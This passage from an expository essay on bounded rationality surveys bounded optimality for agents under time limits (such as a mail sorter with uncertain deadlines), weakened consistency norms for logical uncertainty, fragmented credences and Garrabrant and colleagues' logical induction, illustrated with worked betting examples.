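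Speed affects a program's value because the environment keeps changing while the program computes. In tournament chess, a program that searches every line to the end of the game would choose perfect moves but lose on time, perhaps taking 10^50 times too long. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected score against human grandmasters under tournament rules, although nobody knows which.

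Russell and Subramanian work out a smaller case completely. An automatic mail sorter reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It must act before the next letter arrives, or the letters jam. The sorter has several reading procedures, and a program runs some of them in a fixed order. When time is up, the sorter uses the answer from the most accurate procedure that has finished.

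If the arrival time of the next letter is known in advance, the best program is the most accurate one that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second carries a penalty c, the best program is the one with the highest accuracy minus c times its running time. This is the same trade-off as in the $3 computation, except that the designer settles it once, for all letters.

In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, the deadline is uncertain and equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. A program that has no answer by then scores nothing. The three procedures in the example take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have accuracies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7.

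| Program | Calculation | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7-second procedure only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

No sequence does better than 0.25, so the most accurate procedure is not the best one to run.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter that could choose among 40 neural networks, with slower networks reading more accurately. Performance was best at about six letters a minute, where the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. They assumed the relation between speed and accuracy, so a real sorter might gain more or less. The optimality proof covers only sequences of the procedures supplied,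 and a different kind of program might do better on the same hardware.

### As good as the best, on a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is hard to use in general results, because a slightly faster chip can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser version, called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

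V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

V* is a program's lowest value across environments of complexity n, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. Once the environments are complex enough, program l running on kM matches the worst-case performance of any rival running on M. The definition is useful only if k is fairly small, since a program that needs a machine a billion times faster is not a practical alternative.

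This looser standard allows a solution for unknown deadlines. The designer takes the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on, doubling each time. The machine runs these programs one after another and gives the best answer it has when a signal announces the deadline.

A machine four times faster is enough to make up for the wasted runs. Suppose the deadline comes after 5 seconds. The program for 8 seconds does at least as well as any program that has only 5. Running the programs for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds takes at most 15 seconds on the original machine, and so at most 3.75 seconds on the faster one. The same reasoning works for other deadlines, because the next deadline on the list is always less than twice the real one, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than twice as long as the last run alone.

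With the three reading procedures above, the combined program has an answer with an accuracy of 0.7 after 2.75 seconds on the faster machine. On the original machine, the sequence that runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has only its first answer by then, with an accuracy of 0.2.

If each second costs money and there is no deadline, the combined program cannot determine when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it a threshold for answer quality, much like Simon's. Somebody has to calculate this threshold from the cost of time. They do not cover deadlines that arrive without warning.

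### Agents that pay for computation and agents with few states

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) combines the two ideas. The agent chooses a program, and the agent's utility depends on the payoff and the program's cost. The cost may represent running time, memory, or even how hard the program is to think of.

In their first example, an agent wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. If the agent chooses its program after seeing the number, the best program simply prints the right answer, "prime" or "not prime". They avoid this by giving the agent probabilities for whether the number is prime, how long each program will take and whether its output will be right. Some of the situations with positive probability are impossible worlds.

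The verdict then depends on those probabilities. Halpern and colleagues expect many agents to pass on all but simple numbers. But only about 4 percent of the numbers below 2^40 are prime, so if each is equally likely to come up, an agent that knows this proportion can say "not prime" without computing anything and expect to win about $925.

Charging for information can also make a familiar bias, giving too much weight to first impressions, look sensible. Suppose an agent earns 1 for guessing correctly which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Each signal it reads points to the truth 70 percent of the time and costs 0.03. Going with the majority of signals makes its guess right 78.4 percent of the time after three signals and 83.7 percent after five. After subtracting the cost of the signals, its expected payoff is 0.694 with three and 0.687 with five. If it has to choose the number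 in advance, it should read three and ignore the rest, however strongly the later signals point the other way. Halpern and colleagues use a model of this kind to explain the bias.

Their other approach does not penalize computation but limits the agent's memory. The agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves from one to another as signals arrive. In each round it chooses between a safe action, which has a payoff of 0, and a risky one, which has a payoff of 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a switch between good and bad times. The agent never sees its payoffs and gets a signal only after taking the risky action.

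The four possible signals have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in good times, and the same probabilities in reverse order in bad times. Halpern and colleagues designed an automaton whose states are ordered like the rungs of a ladder. It plays safe on the bottom rung and takes the risk on every other rung. The first signal moves it up a rung, the fourth moves it down, and it ignores the other two. Because it learns nothing while playing safe, it occasionally steps up from the bottom rung to check whether times have changed.

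Even an agent that always knew whether times were good could earn only 0.5 per round on average, since times are good only half the time. Always playing safe, always taking the risk, and choosing at random all earn 0. In experiments, an automaton with five states earned more than 0.4, and one with two states earned more than 0.15.

Halpern and colleagues also present a theorem that the average payoff approaches the maximum as the number of states grows, provided that the chance of a change shrinks fast enough. The chance of leaving the bottom rung must also shrink towards zero, but more slowly than the chance of a change. The printed theorem omits the requirement that it shrink towards zero, but without that requirement the automaton would keep losing money on experiments in bad times.

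### Who finds the best program?

An obvious objection is that someone other than the agent does the optimising. The sorter's designer knows how accurate and how fast each procedure is and how often letters arrive. Halpern and colleagues chose the best rate of experimenting for their automaton in a setting whose probabilities they had fixed. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) accepts that such verdicts about the best way to proceed are conditional on the agent's limits and on what counts as going well for the agent. The probabilities in the calculation need not be the agent's own.

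The designer may also be bounded. Nobody can search through 2^(2^26) chess programs, and a designer who wonders how long to search faces the same regress as the agent.

Bounded optimality can be defended against part of this objection, because its target is well defined. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest value. The standard therefore never requires more than the machine can do, even if the designer can't find a program that meets it.

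In restricted settings, designers can find the best program. For uncertain deadlines, Russell and Subramanian give a method whose number of steps is proportional to the total running time of the procedures multiplied by the square of their number. For 40 networks that take 1 to 40 seconds, this product is about 1.3 million, whereas an exhaustive search would compare 2^40, or about a trillion, sequences of networks ordered by accuracy. The designer does this work once and the sorter benefits with every letter, so it hardly matters whether the designer spent the ideal amount of time on the search.

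Russell and Subramanian show that the loss stays small if the designer leaves a learning algorithm to find the procedures and estimate their accuracy from examples. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. With enough examples, these conditions hold with high probability. But the result holds only for kinds of procedure that an algorithm can learn this way, and only if future letters resemble past ones. The designer still has to know the running times and the pattern of deadlines in advance.

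The lack of knowledge is more serious in the bet on a digit of pi. A designer who builds a small machine for a long series of such bets might have it always take the guaranteed 0.6, assuming that the digits are pseudorandom. No one has proved this, so the designer is also logically uncertain and can at best learn from digits that others have computed.

The designer also has to choose a class of decisions to optimise for, and a single bet, like Aaronson's question about 432,150, belongs to many such classes. Whichever class is chosen, the best program may lose a bet on a particular digit or misread a particular letter, because bounded optimality requires only that no other program do better on average.

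## Do weaker rules of consistency tell a bounded agent what to do now?

Bounded optimality judges a program over many decisions. Other proposals still judge a single decision but require less consistency. An agent's credences at a given moment have to fit only some of the logical consequences of its beliefs, such as those it has worked out or finds obvious. These weaker rules still exclude some plain mistakes, and they allow the agent to be unsure of a digit of pi. But they don't specify how unsure it should be, and the choice in the pi bet depends on its degree of uncertainty.

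### Consistency with what the agent has worked out

Ian Hacking replied to Savage in 1967 that someone can know p, and know that p implies q, and still not know q because they have never connected the two. For that person, q might be false, even though it follows from what they know. Hacking therefore tied the probability axioms to what the person knows. A logical truth must have credence 1 once the person knows it is a logical truth, and their credence that one of two claims is true must equal the sum of their credences in each once they know that the claims exclude each other.

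This also weakens the Dutch book argument. Before drawing up the truth table, Pettigrew's student thinks Peirce's law might be false, in which case the 15-cent bet against it would gain 85 cents, so the student can't tell that the bet is a sure loss. Once all four rows have come out true, the student can see that the bet must lose and has to refuse it. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has no such excuse, because anyone who understands the words knows that exactly one of the two is true.

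In the pi bet, the agent knows that the digit is either 0 or 1, so its credences in the two values must add up to 1. Hacking's rule allows a credence of 0.5 that the digit is 1, which favours the sure 0.6, but it also allows a credence of 0.7, which favours option 1.

An agent can satisfy this rule more easily by reasoning less, because its credences have to meet fewer constraints when it has drawn fewer consequences. A student who never starts the truth table can keep credence 0.8 in Peirce's law forever. The rule requires credences to fit the reasoning the agent has already done, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should have done more.

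Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, explicitly represents the limit on reasoning as a limited stock of deductions. Credences cover a limited set of sentences and have to obey the laws of probability only as far as those deductions show what the laws require. Two sentences must have the same credence if the stock contains a proof that they are equivalent, but their credences may differ if every such proof lies outside it. Credences that are acceptable relative to one stock can therefore be unacceptable relative to a larger one.

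Gaifman cites Michael Rabin's randomised test for prime numbers. A prime always passes, while an odd composite number passes each round with probability at most 1/4. Suppose a bettor knows no factorisation of some large odd number and gives credence 0.01 to its being prime. If the number passes ten independent rounds, the bettor's credence rises to at least 0.9999, because a composite number had less than one chance in a million of passing them all. A bettor who started at 0.5 would end up with nearly the same credence. Nobody knows a comparable test for remote binary digits of pi, so the decision in the pi bet depends on the starting credence, and Gaifman's conditions allow both 0.5 and 0.7.

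### Being unsure of a logical fact

Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra shift, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. Conditioning on the shift cannot explain that support, because they were already certain of the shift, and conditioning on a certainty leaves every probability unchanged. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

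In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber proposes the solution that physicists learned a logical fact, namely that the theory entails the shift. If h is the theory and e the evidence, Garber treats "h entails e" as a further sentence, which can have any credence from 0 to 1. One condition connects this sentence with its meaning, which is that the credence in "h, and h entails e" must equal the credence in "h, and h entails e, and e".

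Suppose a physicist has credence 0.3 in h. Her credence that h entails e is 0.5 supposing h is true and 0.2 supposing h is false. When she learns that h does entail e, her credence in h rises to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.14), or about 0.52. If the 0.5 and the 0.2 had been swapped, the same discovery would have lowered her credence in h to about 0.15. Garber's condition permits both assignments, so it allows a logical discovery to support a theory but does not guarantee that it will.

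In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that this approach has serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the problem of old evidence. He thinks a classical Bayesian solution exists. If he is right, physicists do not need Garber's extra sentences to explain the case of Mercury. But the bettor on pi still needs some way to represent doubt about a logical fact, because that doubt is the whole difficulty in the bettor's case.

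Garber's sentences allow such doubt, but he keeps the ordinary axioms for "and", "or" and "not", so an agent must still be certain of everything a truth table can establish. The student's doubt about Peirce's law would again be irrational. In the pi bet, let h be the definition of pi and e the claim that the digit is 1. An agent certain of h must be at least as confident of e as of "h entails e". Neither credence is fixed, so the agent may again have credence 0.5 or 0.7 in e.

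In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) uses states of the world to represent an agent's doubt about a mathematical fact. The agent chooses between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is, say, 7, and otherwise holds $200. Lipman supposes that it holds $200. In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state. If all states are logically consistent, the digit is the same in all of them, and the theory can't distinguish the box from a certain $200. To represent the agent's doubt, the theory needs one of Hintikka's impossible worlds, here a state in which the digit is 7.

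Lipman sees several problems with adding all the impossible states. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, Lipman counts at least 100,000 states, and Savage's axioms would require the agent to rank every way of attaching payoffs to them. That is an odd requirement for an agent with limited powers. Some of the new states would be bizarre, such as one in which 200 times 1 is not 200. The axioms also concern what the agent would prefer after learning various facts, which would now include the "fact" that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a.

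Lipman therefore derives the impossible states from the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers the $100, it must think that the box might be empty, so the economist adds a state in which it is. Someone who cares only about the expected sum of money and gives each of the ten digits credence 0.1 values the box at $180 and takes it. Someone with the same aim who prefers the $100 must have credence above 1/2 that the digit is 7. Lipman's framework allows both, as well as people who choose differently when they receive the same information in a logically equivalent form.

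An economist can use this framework to describe whichever option an agent prefers in the pi bet, but an agent that is still deciding gets no advice from it. Lipman counts this as an advantage for his purpose. The calculation is the economist's description of what the agent manages to do, so nobody needs to ask how a bounded agent could carry it out.

### Why not require only the obvious?

A rule that gives advice needs more content. One might list the obvious implications and require every agent to respect them. If A obviously implies B, an agent's credence in B must then be at least as high as its credence in A. For example, nobody who understands "and" should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

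Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that a single set of credences cannot obey this rule without obeying much stricter ones. Suppose a proof leads from A₁ to A₁₀₀₀ by 999 obvious steps. The rule then requires

c(A₁) ≤ c(A₂) ≤ … ≤ c(A₁₀₀₀),

so an agent that is certain of A₁ must be certain of A₁₀₀₀, even if nobody could see the connection at a glance. Long proofs often consist of obvious steps, and the rule brings back much of the omniscience it was meant to avoid.

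If the rule allowed credence to drop by 0.001 at each step, an agent certain of A₁ would no longer have to be certain of A₁₀₀₀, and could give it credence 0.001. But the agent could then also be slightly more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny" while considering both sentences together, which is the kind of mistake the rule should exclude.

Dropping the consistency requirements altogether makes it hard to say what maximising expected utility means. Elga and Rayo imagine someone who has to press a piano key with a finger of the left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same act, but if credences need not be coherent, the two descriptions can have different expected utilities. The theory would need a reason to use one description rather than the other.

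### One mind with several credence functions

Elga and Rayo's answer is fragmentation, an idea they take from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. On this view, one agent has several credence functions, each coherent by itself and each tied to a choice condition, a type of situation in which the agent chooses. Suppose two people are trying to solve a six-letter crossword entry that ends in MT. Both can spell "dreamt", and both would say at once that it ends in MT if asked. Only one of them thinks of it while looking at the blanks. The other has the information but cannot access it for this purpose.

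An access table lists each of the agent's choice conditions with its credence function. Under Elga and Rayo's Fragmented Choice Rule, an agent should maximise expected utility using the credence function for its current condition. If the table has only one row, this is the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility.

Aaronson's product, 37 × 43 = 1591, shows how this works. Suppose an agent can earn £100 by naming the prime factors of 1591, gets nothing for a wrong answer, and can take £5 instead of answering. With illustrative credences, its access table might look like this:

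| Choice condition | Credence that "37 × 43 = 1591" is true | Expected payoff of answering "37 and 43" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has just asked for 37 × 43 | 0.99 | £99 | Answer |
| Someone has asked for the factors of 1591, and the agent is not thinking of 37 or 43 | 0.01 | £1 | Take the £5, if no other answer seems likelier |

The agent has the same mind and arithmetical skills in both rows. Under the Fragmented Choice Rule, it can rationally take the £5 in the second condition, although it would answer confidently in the first. Elga and Rayo would not conclude from the second row alone that the agent doubts the multiplication, because on their view what an agent believes depends on how it would behave across all its choice conditions.

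The agent in the second row must not yet have multiplied 37 by 43. In Elga and Rayo's simple model, what an agent learns in one condition immediately updates every row, so an agent that had done the multiplication could also factor 1591. But people often work out a product and later fail to factor it. Elga and Rayo say they assumed perfect memory for simplicity and that a more general model would probably leave some rows unchanged.

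Elga and Rayo assign credences only to genuinely possible worlds, and 37 times 43 is 1591 in all of them. The sentence "37 × 43 = 1591" is false in some of these worlds because people there use the symbols differently. One objection is that this turns ignorance of mathematics into ignorance of language. The logician Gottlob Frege believed that every concept has an extension, roughly the set of things that fall under it, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction. Frege was wrong about extensions and not just about words. Elga and Rayo reply that we can ascribe the mathematical belief to Frege because his access table predicts the assertions and inferences that go with it. This explains how he could have the belief, but the probabilities behind his choices still concern the truth of sentences.

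### Thinking one step at a time

The exact version of the theory covers "and", "or" and "not". In each choice condition, the agent's credences must treat these words correctly only for the sentences it is attending to. This prevents the long chain of inequalities from building up in a single row.

In Elga and Rayo's example, Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

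((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The sentence is a contradiction, because its first part is true exactly when it is sunny, its last part exactly when it is windy, and its middle part rules out both together. Watson does not see this at first. Suppose his initial credence is 0.2. If he has to decide immediately, he expects to gain 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15, so by the Fragmented Choice Rule he should buy a bet that cannot win.

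Watson can also think through the sentence one part at a time. When he attends to "S" and "not-W", he learns how the truth of "S and not-W" depends on them, and he conditions on that. After enough steps, his credence in the whole sentence falls to 0 and he declines the bet.

Elga and Rayo treat each choice of what to think about as an act with an expected utility. If Watson is sure that thinking will settle the question, he expects 0.2 × (£100 − £5) = £19 from thinking first, so he should do it if it costs him less than £4. This is the earlier calculation of what a computation is worth, and it leads to the same regress. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that at some point an agent must choose without weighing whether the deliberation that led to the choice was worth doing.

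### Who decides what is obvious?

Even these local requirements can be too strict. In an example that Elga and Rayo credit to the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player gives credence 4/52 to a card from a shuffled deck being an ace, 13/52 to its being a heart and 1/52 to its being the ace of hearts. If the player is attending to "ace" and "heart", local coherence requires credence 16/52 in "ace or heart". But in many settings we would not call a player irrational for missing that sum in the middle of a game. Elga and Rayo accept the point. They expect a realistic account of what is obvious to people to be too messy for a concise definition, and they think different standards will suit different discussions.

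What the norm requires depends on what "obvious" means. If it means whatever the agent notices, an agent that fails to notice that "sunny and windy" implies "sunny" has done nothing wrong. If it means what the agent ought to notice, we need a separate standard for how much a bounded agent ought to notice, which was part of the original question. A psychologist could measure what most people see within a few seconds, and that would give a usable standard for people, but not for bounded agents in general.

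Choice conditions raise a similar problem. A theorist who added a separate row for every slight change of circumstances could make almost any behaviour look rational. Elga and Rayo want the rows to be fine enough to capture what the agent is rationally disposed to do, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. This is reasonable advice for building a model, but two theorists could both follow it and still disagree about whether a particular choice was a mistake.

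### The credence that remains open

Even if everyone agreed on what is obvious, an agent facing its first bet on the 10^100-th digit of pi would find nothing obvious that favours 0 or 1. Elga and Rayo's theory allows a credence of 0.5 in the relevant row, but also 0.7.

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* discusses a related example from Kurt Gödel. He claimed that for each n, one can look for a digit other than 0 between the n-th and the n²-th decimal digits of pi, and that the probability that there always is one approaches 1 as the checks succeed for larger and larger n. The philosopher George Boolos asked at which n the probability would exceed 0.999. The weaker rules of consistency don't determine that n, but they do prevent a successful check from lowering the agent's confidence in the general claim, provided that the agent sees that the claim implies each instance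 and conditions on the result. If its credence is 0.45 in the general claim and 0.9 in the next instance, a success raises its credence in the general claim to 0.45/0.9 = 0.5.

One way to fix the number is to choose the credence with the best worst-case score. If the penalty is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 or 0), a credence of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever the digit is, while a credence of 0.7 gets 0.49 if the digit is 0. This rule selects even odds from the first bet. However, *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* dismisses worst-case scoring as trivial, because it recommends 1/2 for every problem that the agent cannot solve exactly. The agent would have to give credence 1/2 to the claim that a large number is prime, even if it knew that only 4 percent of such numbers are.

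Defenders of the weaker rules can reply that a norm may constrain credences without determining them. Elga and Rayo point out that even someone who considers certain starting credences irrational may want a theory of what to do given those credences. The constraints can also settle what an agent should do. In another of their examples, Watson must solve a hard logic puzzle within seconds or a bomb will go off, and he learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Looking at it is plainly rational, but standard theory implies that he is already certain of the answer and would gain nothing by looking.

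The pi bet also has a definite answer if the agent can first turn over a free card that shows the correct digit. Looking is then the better choice at every credence strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent does not need to know which credence is right.

The defenders' reply shows that the weaker rules have content, and it is compatible with the argument against a general standard of optimal action. Without the card, the choice again depends on a credence that the rules leave open. Elga and Rayo mention an alternative by Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring, who keep a single credence function and constrain how it changes over time. Such constraints can apply to the bettor who never moves from 0.7.

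## How can beliefs about logic be judged by the way they change?

If a bookmaker has computed a distant binary digit of pi and found that it is 0, they can make a Dutch book against a bettor whose credence in each value is 0.5 by selling the bettor a bet on 1. To be safe from every such bookmaker, the bettor would have to know every logical fact that any of them knows.

Hacking's rule excuses sure losses that the bettor cannot recognise, but it also excuses a bettor who keeps credence 0.7 through thousands of digits. In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues restrict the bookmakers' computing power instead, and ask whether any such bookmaker could win without limit over an endless series of bets. The series has to be endless because a very simple program can win any finite number of bets by having the right answers built in.

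### A market in sentences

The theory treats credences as prices. Each day, a reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means the reasoner has credence 0.3 in the sentence and will buy or sell shares in it at that price. The series of daily prices is called a market, and a computer must be able to work out every price in it.

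A deductive process is a list of proved sentences that grows from day to day. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears on this list, but those with no short proof appear late.

Traders take the place of the bookmakers. A trader is a program that writes an order each day, stating how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The order can depend on the prices up to and including that day. An efficiently computable trader must write the order for day n within a time limit that is some fixed power of n. A stricter limit, such as n² for every trader, would allow markets that are easier to compute but miss more patterns.

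To judge a trader, we need to value shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* considers every way of marking sentences true or false that treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes everything on the current list true. We can call these the plausible worlds of that day. Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The trader pays $2.47 in total. Its gain or loss depends on the world:

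| Plausible world | Before "1 + 1 = 2" is on the list | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach's conjecture true | +$0.53 | +$0.53 |
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach's conjecture false | +$1.53 | +$1.53 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach's conjecture true | −$6.47 | no longer plausible |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach's conjecture false | −$5.47 | no longer plausible |

Once the proof arrives, the trader has gained at least 53 cents, even if nobody ever settles Goldbach's conjecture.

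A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Because the definition uses plausible worlds, it also covers sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could exploit it by repeating the purchase.

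### A hundred digits at 30 cents

If the market prices "this digit is 1" at 0.3 for each of 100 remote, pseudorandom binary digits of pi, a trader can buy one share of each sentence for $30 in total. About half of the digits turn out to be 1, so the trader receives about $50 and gains about $20. If the digits behave like coin tosses, the trader has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of losing money, which happens only if fewer than 30 digits are 1s.

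A $20 gain is not yet exploitation, because it is limited. If the market keeps pricing such digits at 0.3, the trader can keep buying, but it has to control how much it risks. Suppose the n-th digit appears on the list on day 2^n, and the trader buys a share in one new digit every day. After 1,000 days, the list contains only nine of the digits. The trader has spent almost $300 on shares in the others, and it would lose all of that in the plausible world where those digits are all 0. Its possible loss keeps growing, so this is not exploitation, even if its bets are good.

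The trader can avoid this by buying one share and waiting until the list settles that digit before it buys another. It then never has more than 30 cents in unsettled bets. Each bet gains 70 cents or loses 30 cents. An early run of 0s can put the trader in debt, but about half of the digits it bets on are 1s in the long run, so its average gain per bet approaches 20 cents. Its total therefore never falls below some fixed amount and eventually grows without limit, which means the trader exploits the market.

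A similar trader can exploit prices closer to 0.5 by buying only when the price is below 0.49, which gains it at least a cent per bet on average. If the price were below 0.49 on infinitely many of the days when the trader was free to buy, its gains would grow without limit. Other traders can cover the remaining days, and traders that sell above 0.51 rule out high prices in the same way. A logical inductor must therefore price each new digit between 0.49 and 0.51 from some day on. The same argument works for any smaller margin, so the price converges to 0.5.

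Waiting for each bet to settle is safe but very slow. A trader that buys on day 1 and then waits for each digit to settle before buying again makes its next purchases on days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536. *Logical Induction* notes that such traders make proofs easy and that cleverer ones could exploit the market faster. But a trader that limits its risk can't earn much from digits that take so long to settle.

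### How to build a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, a computer can produce a market that meets the criterion. This is not obvious, since there are infinitely many efficiently computable traders and each can react to the prices. The method gives the traders budgets, combines their orders, and looks for prices at which the combined order cannot make a significant profit.

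The algorithm needs budgets because nobody can tell in advance which traders will run up unlimited losses. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could cost more than its budget in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market never loses more than some fixed amount, say $7, so its copy with a budget of $8 can trade without restriction. A copy that has made money can place larger orders, because its gains add to what it can afford to lose.

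The algorithm then weights the orders from trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds all the orders together, bringing in one more trader each day. The weights shrink fast enough that the copies can never lose more than $2 in total.

Finally, the algorithm sets the prices. Suppose there is only one sentence, and at a price of p dollars one trader wants to buy 10 × (0.6 − p) shares and another wants to buy 30 × (0.4 − p), where a negative number means selling. At $0.45, the first buys 1.5 shares and the second sells 1.5, so their orders cancel. If the traders together still wanted to buy at $1, the algorithm could set the price at $1, because nobody can profit by paying a dollar for a share that pays at most a dollar.

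With many sentences, a trader's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of others. We can find suitable prices using a rule that raises the price of every sentence the traders want to buy, lowers the price of every sentence they want to sell, and keeps all prices between 0 and 1. If the orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders' combined order cannot make a profit in any world.

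Requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with the price prevents a paradox. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would trade at every price. If the trader's orders must change continuously, there is some price between buying and selling at which it does not trade.

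The algorithm only approximates the fixed point, so the combined order can gain up to 2^(−n) dollars on day n, which adds up to at most $1 over all days. If an efficiently computable trader exploited the market, one of its copies would gain without limit. The other copies can't lose more than $2 altogether, so the combined order would also gain without limit. That contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

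### What the prices must learn

The theorems in *Logical Induction* follow from the criterion, so they hold for every logical inductor. The simplest is that the price of each sentence converges. If a sentence's price kept falling below 40 cents and rising back above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one. It would gain at least 20 cents each time without risking more than 40 cents on a share.

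A logical inductor's prices converge to limits that satisfy all the probability axioms. The price of every theorem approaches 1, and the price of every disprovable sentence approaches 0. On any given day, the prices may violate the probability axioms.

No computable reasoner could satisfy the axioms completely on any day. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that if probabilities are assigned to sentences of arithmetic and every true sentence must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities. If only provable sentences must have probability 1, a formula can define the probabilities, but no computer can calculate them. A program that could calculate them to within 0.1 could separate all the provable sentences from all the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do.

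Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve for provable and refutable sentences, since a reasoner could give everything credence 0 and switch to 1 whenever a proof arrived. A logical inductor must do better by recognising patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, one for each day, and the n-th theorem takes 10^(n−1) days to prove. By the provability induction theorem, the price of the n-th theorem on day n, which is the inductor's credence in it, approaches 1 as n grows. From some day on, the inductor therefore has credence above 0.99 in each new theorem on the day it comes up, though the proof of the twentieth arrives only on day 10^19. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these theorems at 99 cents or less, one at a time, and collect a dollar for each when its proof arrived.

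The general rule behind the sentences need not be provable. For instance, a program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, even though no proof covers all inputs at once. Running the program on input n proves the rule for n, but may take an enormous number of steps. The traders need only the claim "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", which is easy to write down. *Logical Induction* compares this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without rigorous proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

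The result for pseudorandom sequences makes the argument about the 100 digits precise. It applies to a sequence of sentences that a program can quickly write down and that the axioms eventually settle. Such a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences approaches p in the whole sequence and in every infinite part of it that an efficient rule can pick out. The rule may use the market's prices. If the sequence is pseudorandom, the price of the n-th sentence on day n converges to p. Each sentence's price still goes to 0 or 1 later, once its answer is known.

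Because the rule may use the market's prices, whether a sequence is pseudorandom depends partly on how much computation goes into those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm can run for far longer than the traders do, so it might compute the 2^n-th digit of pi by day n. Their example therefore uses digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that by n = 4 the position has too many digits to write out in the observable universe. If the digits of pi at these positions are as unpredictable as they seem, the credence that the n-th of them is a 7 converges to 10 percent.

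Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run, in the sense that about 80 percent of the sentences they price near 80 percent are true, provided that fraction converges. It may not converge. Suppose one sentence depends on whether a remote digit of pi is even, the next 10 all depend on a second digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on. If the seventh group is true, at least 90 percent of the sentences so far are true. If the eighth is then false, at most 10 percent are. A reasoner who gives each sentence credence 0.5 will look badly calibrated most of the time, though nobody could have done better without computing the digits. A stronger version of the result on pseudorandom sequences shows that the price still converges to 0.5 in this case.

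### What the criterion does not promise

*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. Its algorithm has 12 of them, although Garrabrant and colleagues designed it only to be computable and hard to exploit. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning about logic. The evidence is good because most of the list predates their work, but many of the 12 properties hold only in the limit. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, cautiously presents logical induction as one way to assign something like probabilities to unproved statements.

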